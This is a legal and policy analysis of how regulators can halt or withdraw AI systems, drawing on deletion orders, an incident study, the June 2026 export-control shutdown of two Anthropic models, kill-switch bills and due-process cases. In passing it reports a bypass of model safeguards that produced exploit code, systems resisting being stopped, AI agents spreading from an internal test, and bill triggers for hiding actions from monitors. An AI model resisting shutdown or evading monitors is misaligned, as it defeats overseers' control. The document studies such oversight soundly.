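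The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days from the final order, which the FTC issued in May 2021, to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts. The company had 90 days from the final order to delete the face embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces) of users who had not expressly consented to them, and every model or algorithm "developed in whole or in part using" face data and other biometric details from the app's users.

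The words "in part" make the order severe. If Everalbum had trained a model on a million photos and only a thousand had come from Ever, it would have had to delete the whole model. The rule is still sensible, because engineers have no dependable way to remove the influence of a thousand photos without retraining the model. A narrower rule would also let a company keep its model by mixing in enough lawful data.

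In February 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania approved a similar order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in its shops. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) barred the company from using the technology in its shops or online for five years. Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the photos and videos, along with any data, models or algorithms "derived in whole or in part therefrom". It had 60 days to tell outside recipients, except government bodies, to delete their copies and confirm in writing that they had. Because of that exception, a police force that had received the photos could keep them.

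"Derived" in Rite Aid's order probably covers more than "developed using" in Everalbum's. An engineer could have the old model label new, lawful photos, then train a second model on those labels. None of the original photos would have been used to train the second model, so a company under Everalbum's order could argue that it may keep that model. The argument would be much weaker under Rite Aid's order, because the second model's abilities come from the first.

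Everalbum and Rite Aid both had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Everalbum also had to produce records within ten days of a written request, and FTC staff could interview willing employees or pose as customers. The FTC said Rite Aid's chief executive had to certify compliance with its order every year.

A sworn statement gives executives a good reason to tell the truth, but the FTC cannot use it to check whether a copy remains. Perez notes that anyone can copy a model's weights quickly and that further training can make a copy hard to recognise. A digital fingerprint of the file would identify an exact copy, but altering a single number in the file would change the fingerprint completely. Comparing behaviour works better, since two models that mislabel the same unusual faces probably have a common origin, but for that the FTC would need the deleted model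 or a record of its answers. The FTC should therefore have the company run the model on a secret set of test images before deleting it, and should keep the results.

Checking that a company has stopped using a model is easier than checking that it has deleted every copy. Rite Aid's cameras hang in shops that inspectors can visit, and its staff would know if they were getting alerts about customers. A ban on use also remains effective if a copy of the model survives. Deletion adds protection against later sale or theft, so the FTC was right to demand both a ban and deletion from Rite Aid.

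### Why published weights cannot be recalled

A recall requires a list of the products and a way to reach them. Tesla had both, as does a company that offers its model only through its own servers. A company that publishes open weights (model parameters that anyone can download, copy and run) usually has neither. The model can run on a computer that never contacts the developer, and anyone who has a copy can alter it or pass it on.

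Even a recall as successful as Tesla's would fail to take a downloaded model out of circulation. If 100,000 people had downloaded the model and 98.8% of them deleted it on request, 1,200 would still have working copies. Unlike the owner of an unrepaired Tesla, any one of them could spread more copies by putting the model back online.

Under Article 93, the Commission could make the provider stop offering the weights, but the provider could not disable copies on other people's computers. California legislators accepted that limit in S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and any modified versions, but only those they controlled.

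US export controls are no better suited to the task. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that they generally don't cover software that its maker has published without restricting further distribution. So the kind of export-control order that the government used against two Anthropic models in June 2026 would probably not have applied to published weights.

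Governments can still restrict the places where people find and run such models. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links from search results for a person's name, although the newspaper notice they led to stayed online. A government could similarly order the websites that distribute models to take one down. The model would be harder to get, but existing copies would survive. None of the instruments Perez surveyed is aimed at these websites.

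Orders to cloud companies to stop running a banned model would be more effective against the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them. Such orders would cut off most casual users but not a well-funded group with its own servers, and they would not stop anyone from running a small model on a laptop. Regulators could still revoke a hospital's or robotaxi company's own permission to operate if it ran a banned model, however many copies were in circulation.

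None of this is a recall, so a government that wants to be able to withdraw a model must restrict it before the developer publishes the weights.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez's incident study found no stop in about 80% of cases and recorded what stopped the rest. He started with the 1,480 incidents, including near misses, in the AI Incident Database as of May 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. He then excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

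Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, usually by the company responsible | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform, cloud company or similar provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 | 13% |

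The first group includes Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, after it produced racist posts. The kill switch that people often imagine belongs to the last group, which was the rarest of the five.

Perez counts a response as a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez codes the case as having no stop because the harm was already complete. He does not count a later software patch either, so a recall like Tesla's would not qualify. The 80% figure therefore includes many cases in which somebody responded, but only after the harm was done.

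Of the 41 court orders, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human-rights claims, and 13 on private claims, such as contract or negligence. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sought a much broader halt. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

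The suit is unlikely to succeed. The groups have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' practices, and then persuade a judge to halt an industry over a harm that has not yet happened. The court orders in Perez's examples each dealt with a single system already in use, such as facial recognition in São Paulo's metro. Even if the groups won, existing models would keep running, because the suit targets the development of new ones.

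### Missing powers and missing switches

Perez also asked whether someone could have stopped the system in the 972 cases where nobody did. In 340 of them, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible only in principle. He classed the gap as legal or institutional in 506 of these, where a stop was technically available but nobody had the authority to use or compel it. He classed it as technical in the remaining 126, where somebody would first have had to build the means of stopping the system.

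That four-to-one split depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez classed harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases it classed as legal gaps. Without those cases, 175 legal gaps and 126 technical ones remain, so 58% are legal. More legal power would still help in many cases, but the study is weak evidence that law is the main obstacle outside online content.

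For AI agents the balance is reversed, with 30 technical gaps and only five legal ones. Fifteen of the 30 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and just six involved software agents, such as those that book travel or write code. This is a good reason to build better ways to stop vehicles and robots, but six cases are too few to establish much about software agents. The database snapshot also predates the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Among the earlier incidents, Perez found only two in which a system seemed to resist being stopped, including one in 2022 when a Cruise car pulled away from a police officer.

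People stopped AI agents in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for simpler tools. Perez does not know whether this is because the agents were more dangerous or because people were more cautious with them. It may be partly because many of the agents were vehicles, which regulators already had the power to take off the road.

The coding is uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Most incidents had no stop, so some of that agreement would have happened by chance. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second. Perez settled the disagreements himself or by rules he had fixed in advance. He also checked 24 incidents on which the models agreed and changed five. This shows that two models can make the same mistake, but it does not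 imply that a fifth of the data is wrong, because he had picked mostly hard cases.

The sample also limits the study, because the database contains harms that somebody noticed and reported, and half of its incidents date from 2024 or later. A bank that quietly switches off a faulty system before anyone is harmed will rarely appear in it. The study therefore shows that harm which becomes public has usually already occurred in full, but not how often attempts to stop a system succeed.

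### Seven binding rules out of forty

The seven instruments with binding stop provisions in Perez's survey are the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law, Korea's two acts, China's two sets of measures and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU Act, Vietnam's law and Korea's older act provide for halting an AI system in operation. The others provide for stopping a service or a flow of content, or for ending a customer's right to use the system.

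The figure of seven out of 40 slightly understates how often the law requires a stop. Thirteen of the 40 are US state laws on chatbots that deal with much the same problem, and none of them requires a stop. Counting them as one instrument would make the figure seven out of 28. Several of the others are technical standards or companies' own policies, which could not bind anyone the way a statute does.

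Perez also left out laws on existing activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, so the count excludes California's power to bar Waymo from its freeways and NHTSA's recalls. Those older laws give regulators clear ways to act against a dangerous car. But someone harmed by an AI system that screens tenants or answers medical questions is much more likely to depend on the forty instruments, most of which give nobody a binding duty or power to stop the system.

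## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the United States had no law written for withdrawing an AI model from the public, so the Commerce Department used an export control. It ordered Anthropic to keep two new models away from every foreign national. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### From release to restoration

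Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

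The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic objected the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune just after midnight that both models were offline. Anthropic's older models kept working.

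The Commerce Department reversed the order in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it.

In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards that had alarmed the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the method in more than 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic also says that whatever gets through is too vague to help an attacker, and this assurance therefore matters more than the 99% figure. The classifier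 also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, so customers got back a slightly less useful model.

### How a licence requirement shut off a model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The notice, known as an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately and without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

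Anthropic had never needed a licence to offer Fable 5, so Commerce had none to revoke. Instead, Commerce imposed a licence requirement that Anthropic could not meet that evening. The legal form was new, but it had the same effect as suspending a permit.

Formally, the order was only a restriction, because it did not apply to American users. But export law treats anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign, even if they live in the United States. An internet address may show that a customer is in Seattle, but not whether she has a green card. Even a good nationality check would have left Anthropic exposed. If 100 million of its users were foreign and the check caught 99% of them, a million would still have had unlicensed access.

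A restriction is narrower than a suspension only if the company can carry it out. Waymo could obey California's freeway ban without stopping its service because it knows where its cars are. Commerce either did not ask whether Anthropic could separate its users in the same way, or issued the order regardless of the answer.

Commerce had less excuse with Mythos 5. Anthropic already knew which organisations were using that model, and each of them could have checked its own staff. Commerce could have exempted them on June 12 instead of waiting two weeks.

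### Whether using a model is an export

Bloomberg printed the directive on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, although Perez, writing in October, calls it unpublished. The directive cites two provisions as its legal basis. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

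Neither provision fits the order well. The second concerns particular countries, but Commerce barred foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

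The more basic problem is that a customer who types a question and reads the answer may not have received an export, because the customer never obtains the model's weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

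Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. The Harvard essay responds persuasively that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

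Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He suggests that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build tools for a cyberattack. That argument might support a control on dangerous answers, but it gives much weaker support to an order that also stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 for harmless tasks such as drafting letters.

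The government's legal case was strongest for Anthropic's own foreign employees, because some of them may handle the weights. Rozenshtein points out that barring them could also exclude researchers needed to fix the problem. Commerce gave up this part of the order first, exempting those employees from the Mythos 5 controls on June 26.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so there was little left for a judge to block.

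The letter also does not explain which military-intelligence use the models would serve. According to Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Commerce has not published a standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied it. The Atlantic Council reports that, in return for the lifting of controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The promise to coordinate on future models goes well beyond fixing the fault. A California robotaxi company that corrects its deficiencies to get a permit back doesn't also have to consult the DMV about its future cars.

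### Was the flaw serious enough?

The warning came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. Rozenshtein reports him as saying that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Sacks said the flaw could make a cyberweapon work, and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

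Anthropic called the flaw narrow. On June 12 it said that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. In its later tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit code, even its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

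These results are strong evidence that the Amazon demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but they don't fully address the government's worry. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, so a flaw found within days of release was a reason to ask what else might get past them. Anthropic says the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that nobody had found a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The government has published nothing that contradicts either statement.

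On the public record, Commerce had good reason to demand a prompt fix but weak grounds for taking the model from everyone. Secret evidence could change that judgement. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern with the company.

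Politics makes the government's account harder to trust. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the company was fighting the label in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as vindication. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were the reason for the order.

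Part of the dispute arose because there was no agreed scale for how severe a bypass is. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would need to use it, and how easily others could find it. A common scale would not have settled who was right in June, but it would have made the disagreement more specific.

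### Executive Order 14,409 and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 on advanced AI. It required agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a framework for companies to voluntarily share their most advanced models before release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

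The directive contradicted the spirit of that clause but not its wording. The clause limits only what section 3 authorises, but Commerce relied on export law. A company that read the order in early June could reasonably have concluded that it needed no approval to release a model, and still have lost the model under the directive.

OpenAI seems to have learned quickly from the order. On June 26 it limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and gave the government their names. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Twelve days later Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Perez attributes the delay to voluntary agreements between OpenAI and the government, so the company was legally free to refuse.

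In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system. The administration had finished its framework in August but not published it, so companies were unsure which models it covered and whether they could share those models with foreign governments. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Conner argues more fully that no single step amounted to licensing, but that after June 12 every developer knew what might happen if it refused a request. He warns that a president could secretly use such a system to favour a party or a business partner. He also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

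Critics on the right had reached a similar view earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, described the executive order as a de facto and involuntary preapproval regime.

Others read the same documents more narrowly. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that section 3(c) ruled out mandatory licensing, although the classified test would be a useful foundation for it. An article in Just Security predicted that courts would immediately block any permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. Mayer Brown says Commerce may have been responding to the two models' hacking abilities, without claiming power over AI models in general.

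The prediction about courts underestimated how much an agency can do before a judge rules. Commerce kept Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks on a doubtful legal theory, then settled. OpenAI agreed, so a court had nothing to review. Lutnick's wording also supports Conner. No law required the government to approve Fable 5, but when Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he said that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

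"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to these two companies that month, though it was less clearly a licensing system. Under such a system, applicants learn what they must show and get something they can rely on once they have shown it. Anthropic got neither, and the published terms don't stop Commerce from sending another letter.

### Hospitals, businesses and foreign buyers

British lawmakers noted that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when Anthropic suspended access to it. Many customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, but some did not know that they needed to. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses to check for software that automatically adopted the newest model, since it might be sending requests to an unavailable model. It also advised that, if access returned with the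 controls still in force, a company might have to stop its foreign employees from using the model through internal tools.

A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year, and a customer can plan for that. If a hospital thought there was a one-in-ten chance each year of another 19-day withdrawal, its expected downtime from withdrawals would be about 46 hours a year, five times as much. Maldonado expects prudent buyers to respond by splitting their work among suppliers and hesitating to use the best American models for critical operations.

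Foreign buyers have an additional reason to hesitate, because the order named them as the danger. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American, and on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an analysis of the consequences for countries that depend on American models, Reddy notes that the government shaped the release terms of two of the most powerful of these within weeks of creating a "voluntary" system. Maldonado calls this a gift to Chinese developers who publish their models' weights, since no US authority can recall those models.

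### Proposals for a better procedure

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should have the power to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent statute. Writing that statute is harder than accepting the principle. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, proposes a procedure that begins with a private warning. The Atlantic Council wants public criteria and a written finding. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill (H.R. 9917), would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

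| | Trigger | Review | Time limit | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The June order | Commerce's view of a security risk | A lawsuit or private talks | None announced | A negotiated settlement |
| Maldonado | Failure to fix a disclosed flaw, or a credible risk of catastrophe | An appeal with set deadlines | Not specified | A verified fix |
| Atlantic Council | A written finding of broad, ongoing harm | An appeal process, with notice to Congress within 48 hours | 30 days unless renewed on new evidence | The order lapses, or the company wins its appeal |
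| AI Kill Switch Act | A defined incident | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | None | None stated |

Under Maldonado's scheme, the government would confidentially describe the flaw to the company and give it a fixed period to repair it. If that failed, officials could require extra safeguards on one kind of request, or limit the model to vetted customers, before considering a full shutdown. She points out that Mythos 5 returned on similar terms, for about a hundred US institutions.

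Sacks says officials asked for a fix first, so the government could argue that it gave Anthropic a chance to comply. If so, that chance lasted only hours and left no public record. A written notice with a deadline would have shown whether Anthropic refused, which is a good reason to require one even when officials are in a hurry.

Maldonado would also make the government show that the dangerous ability is not already available from open-weight or foreign models. Officials should have to consider this, but availability elsewhere should not automatically rule out an order. A hosted model that anyone can use in a browser may help many more criminals than an equally capable one that needs expensive hardware.

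The Atlantic Council's 30-day limit would not have shortened the June order, which lasted 18 days. Its requirement of a written finding of "ongoing harm" would have mattered more, because nobody has shown that the flaw caused any harm. Taken literally, though, that requirement would make the government wait for the first attack. A better rule would let the government act on strong evidence of imminent harm but make the order expire sooner, perhaps after a week.

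### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917 would apply to a company that offers an AI system to others, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, and runs a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, measured at US cloud prices. It would exempt systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary would revise these definitions every year.

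The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. The other kinds require no injury and occur when a system interferes with a lawful shutdown, hides what it is doing from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. The order must be proportionate and could go as far as shutting the system down.

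The bill improves on existing law in what it requires after an order. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would then have to verify this by inspection or audit. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, about 15 times what the smallest covered company earns from the technology each day.

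A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as refusal. So a company shut down at noon on Monday might wait until noon the following Monday for a first decision if it used its full 48 hours. It could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court.

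It also does not set an end date for the order or explain what a company must prove to resume. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty in June. Congress could fix this by requiring each order to state the fault to be corrected and to have a short expiry, like the one Perez proposes for orders to cloud companies.

The bill's triggers also need revision. Researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but no covered incident had occurred, so the Secretary could not have used the bill against it. But the bill would add a new power without stopping Commerce from using export controls again.

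The bill may also not cover the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, while the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties. The government could argue that the test ended once the AI agents reached somebody else's computers, but it shouldn't have to argue this in an emergency.

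Elsewhere the triggers are too easy to meet. Suppose a widely used model performs a billion tasks a month and hides an action from a monitor in one task in ten million. It would produce 100 covered incidents a month, so the Secretary would almost always have grounds for some order. The word "proportionate" would then be the only real limit on the order. The bill should require a minimum level of danger for these incidents too.

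On November 26, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when Democrats will take control of the House and he will join their leadership.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would allow earlier action. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It could therefore apply to a dangerous model still inside a laboratory. It would also leave much more to the Secretary's judgement than a list of incidents does. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill, was rewriting it in November and might go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, according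 to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump could veto either bill, and in September he dismissed AI leaders' calls for a slowdown.

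## Notice, hearings and emergency suspension

Before revoking a licence, a US agency usually has to tell the holder why and give the holder a chance to respond. When safety is at stake, the agency can often act first, but it must then give the holder a prompt hearing that could change the result.

### Who can demand a hearing

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments bar the federal government and the states from taking a person's property without due process of law. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a licence, once issued, may become essential to earning a living, so a state cannot take it back without fair procedure. This rule applies whether the state calls the licence a right or a privilege.

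A permit holder's right to fair procedure depends on the rules for withdrawing the permit. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court found that a racehorse trainer had a property interest in his licence because New York could suspend it only by showing that someone had drugged his horse and that he was at least negligent. California's DMV likewise can suspend a deployment permit only on listed grounds, so the manufacturer can probably demand fair procedure. Doctronic probably cannot, since Utah may end its agreement at any time and for any reason. A taxi owner can demand fair procedure before losing a medallion for misconduct, but has no right to the medallion's scarcity value.

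Companies count as persons under the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, so Waymo can claim a hearing over its permit. Its driving software has no such claim, because the permit belongs to the company. Customers usually have no right to a hearing either. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's authority to receive public payments for their care, even though they might have to move. The Court reasoned that their loss was only an indirect result of action against the home. A court would probably also deny a hearing to a hospital that had built its records system on a suspended AI model.

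### The three factors

The modern test for how much procedure the government must provide comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 the state agency monitoring his health concluded, partly from reports by his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, that he was no longer disabled. It sent him its reasons and invited more evidence before the payments stopped. He could have had a full hearing afterwards, but the process took more than a year, and he argued that the hearing had to come first.

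The Court disagreed after weighing three factors:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far more procedure would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of more procedure.

Eldridge would receive the missed benefits if he won, and his eligibility did not depend on financial need. The decision to end his benefits rested mainly on medical reports. His representative could inspect them and he could respond in writing, so an oral hearing would add little. Holding a hearing before every cut-off would also cost money and continue payments to people who no longer qualified.

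The parties' estimates of the risk of a mistake ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%. The high figure counted only decisions that people had appealed past the first review. The low figure covered all decisions to stop benefits, but left out errors that the agency corrected at that review, typically within two months. An AI regulator's record would be just as ambiguous, because companies with strong cases are the most likely to appeal.

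Justice Brennan's dissent pointed out that Eldridge's home had gone into foreclosure and that he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed, harms that back pay could not repair. A robotaxi company that wins its permit back is usually not even compensated for the revenue it lost in the meantime.

### When the hearing can wait

Bell was a clergyman who drove between three rural communities in Georgia. A five-year-old girl rode her bicycle into the side of his car, and her parents claimed $5,000. Because he was uninsured, Georgia told him to deposit that sum or lose his licence. It gave him a hearing but refused to consider whether he was at fault, although a court ruling that he was not liable would have lifted the suspension. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Georgia had to consider fault before suspending his licence, at least enough to decide whether there was a reasonable possibility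 of a judgment against him. Except in an emergency, the hearing must come before the suspension and must cover the question on which the suspension depends.

Later cases weakened that rule where road safety was at stake. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), an Illinois truck driver lost his licence after his third speeding conviction within a year. The state sent notice three days before the revocation took effect. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed this because he had already had the chance to contest each conviction in court and was really asking for leniency, and because Illinois had a strong interest in removing dangerous drivers quickly. A state can therefore hold the hearing after revocation when it applies fixed rules to facts that a court has already established.

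In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), Massachusetts had suspended a driver's license for 90 days because police reported that he had refused a breath test after a collision. He said that they had not warned him of the penalty, and that he had asked for the test about 20 minutes later. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a trained officer's sworn report was reliable enough for an immediate suspension, especially as the driver could get a same-day hearing by walking into a registry office. Justice Stewart objected that the driver knew the facts as well as the officer did, and that a later hearing could shorten a suspension but not undo it. His doubt about relying on one side's word is persuasive, but it matters less for a driverless car, because the car records what it did.

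An emergency suspension must lead to a prompt hearing and a prompt decision, as the case of Barchi, the trainer, shows. His horse tested positive for a drug after a race in June 1976. He denied any part in it, and two lie-detector tests supported him, but the state suspended him for 15 days. The U.S. Supreme Court held that New York could suspend him on probable cause, relying on its testing official's word before anyone had challenged it. But the law set no date for a hearing and gave the state's racing board 30 days after the hearing to decide. The Court held the suspension unconstitutional because Barchi could have served all of it before anyone ruled on whether he deserved it.

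California's 21-day limit for hearings on immediate orders would be too long for a two-week suspension, which could end before the hearing. It is probably short enough for a freeway ban that lasts months, if the decision comes soon after the hearing. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, if the Secretary did not respond, that would count as a refusal, so a company might never learn why it had lost.

### A hearing that nobody could win

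New York's taxi regulator, the TLC, suspended the licence of any taxi driver arrested for a felony or certain misdemeanours. About nine in ten of these drivers asked for a hearing.

At first, the judges were TLC employees. Their instructions allowed them to consider only whether the driver faced a charge, whether it was still pending, and whether that type of crime was related to public safety. In hundreds of hearings they recommended reinstatement three times. One judge made all three recommendations, and he stopped after his supervisor reprimanded him. From November 2007, judges from a separate city office could consider whether the particular driver was dangerous, and they sometimes sided with the driver. But the TLC's chair made the final decision and never lifted a suspension.

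At least 75% of the suspended drivers eventually got their licences back because their criminal cases ended in their favour. The TLC restored these licences without asking anything more, so it seems unlikely that it thought most of these drivers were dangerous, although a dropped charge does not prove that a driver was safe. In *Nnebe v. Daus* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York agreed that the TLC could suspend drivers before a hearing, but held that the later hearing had to let them show that they posed no direct and substantial threat, even if the charges were true.

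The first drivers sued over this mistake in 2006. The case covered suspensions from June 2003 to February 2020, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Notice of Pendency of Class Action*. Every driver was due at least one dollar, and could claim more if a proper hearing would have led to reinstatement. In March 2025 the city agreed to pay $140 million to more than 19,000 drivers, or roughly $7,000 each before legal fees, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC to Pay $140 Million to Taxi Drivers for License Suspensions* (2025). Robinson's *Cabbies Who Lost Licenses After Arrests Near $140 Million Settlement* (2025) reported that experts thought the settlement could be one of the largest in the city's history.

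A robotaxi hearing could fail in the same way if the hearing officer could consider only whether a recall was still open. Proof that the company had fixed the fault would then make no difference. California also makes this failure more likely by having the DMV's director or a DMV employee rule on the DMV's own order.

### What federal and EU law add

Federal agencies must also follow section 558(c) of title 5 of the U.S. Code. Before an agency starts proceedings to withdraw, suspend or revoke a licence, it must give the holder written notice of the facts or conduct at issue and a chance to demonstrate or achieve compliance. The agency can skip both steps if the holder acted wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

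If Congress created a federal robotaxi permit, a company that had filed its reports late would get notice and time to catch up. A company that had knowingly misled investigators, or whose cars were driving towards road crews, probably would not. The exception for public "interest" could cover almost anything, so the rule protects companies only if courts read it narrowly.

Section 558(c) also covers licences that expire. If the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the licence lasts until the federal agency decides, so the agency cannot end it by leaving the application unanswered.

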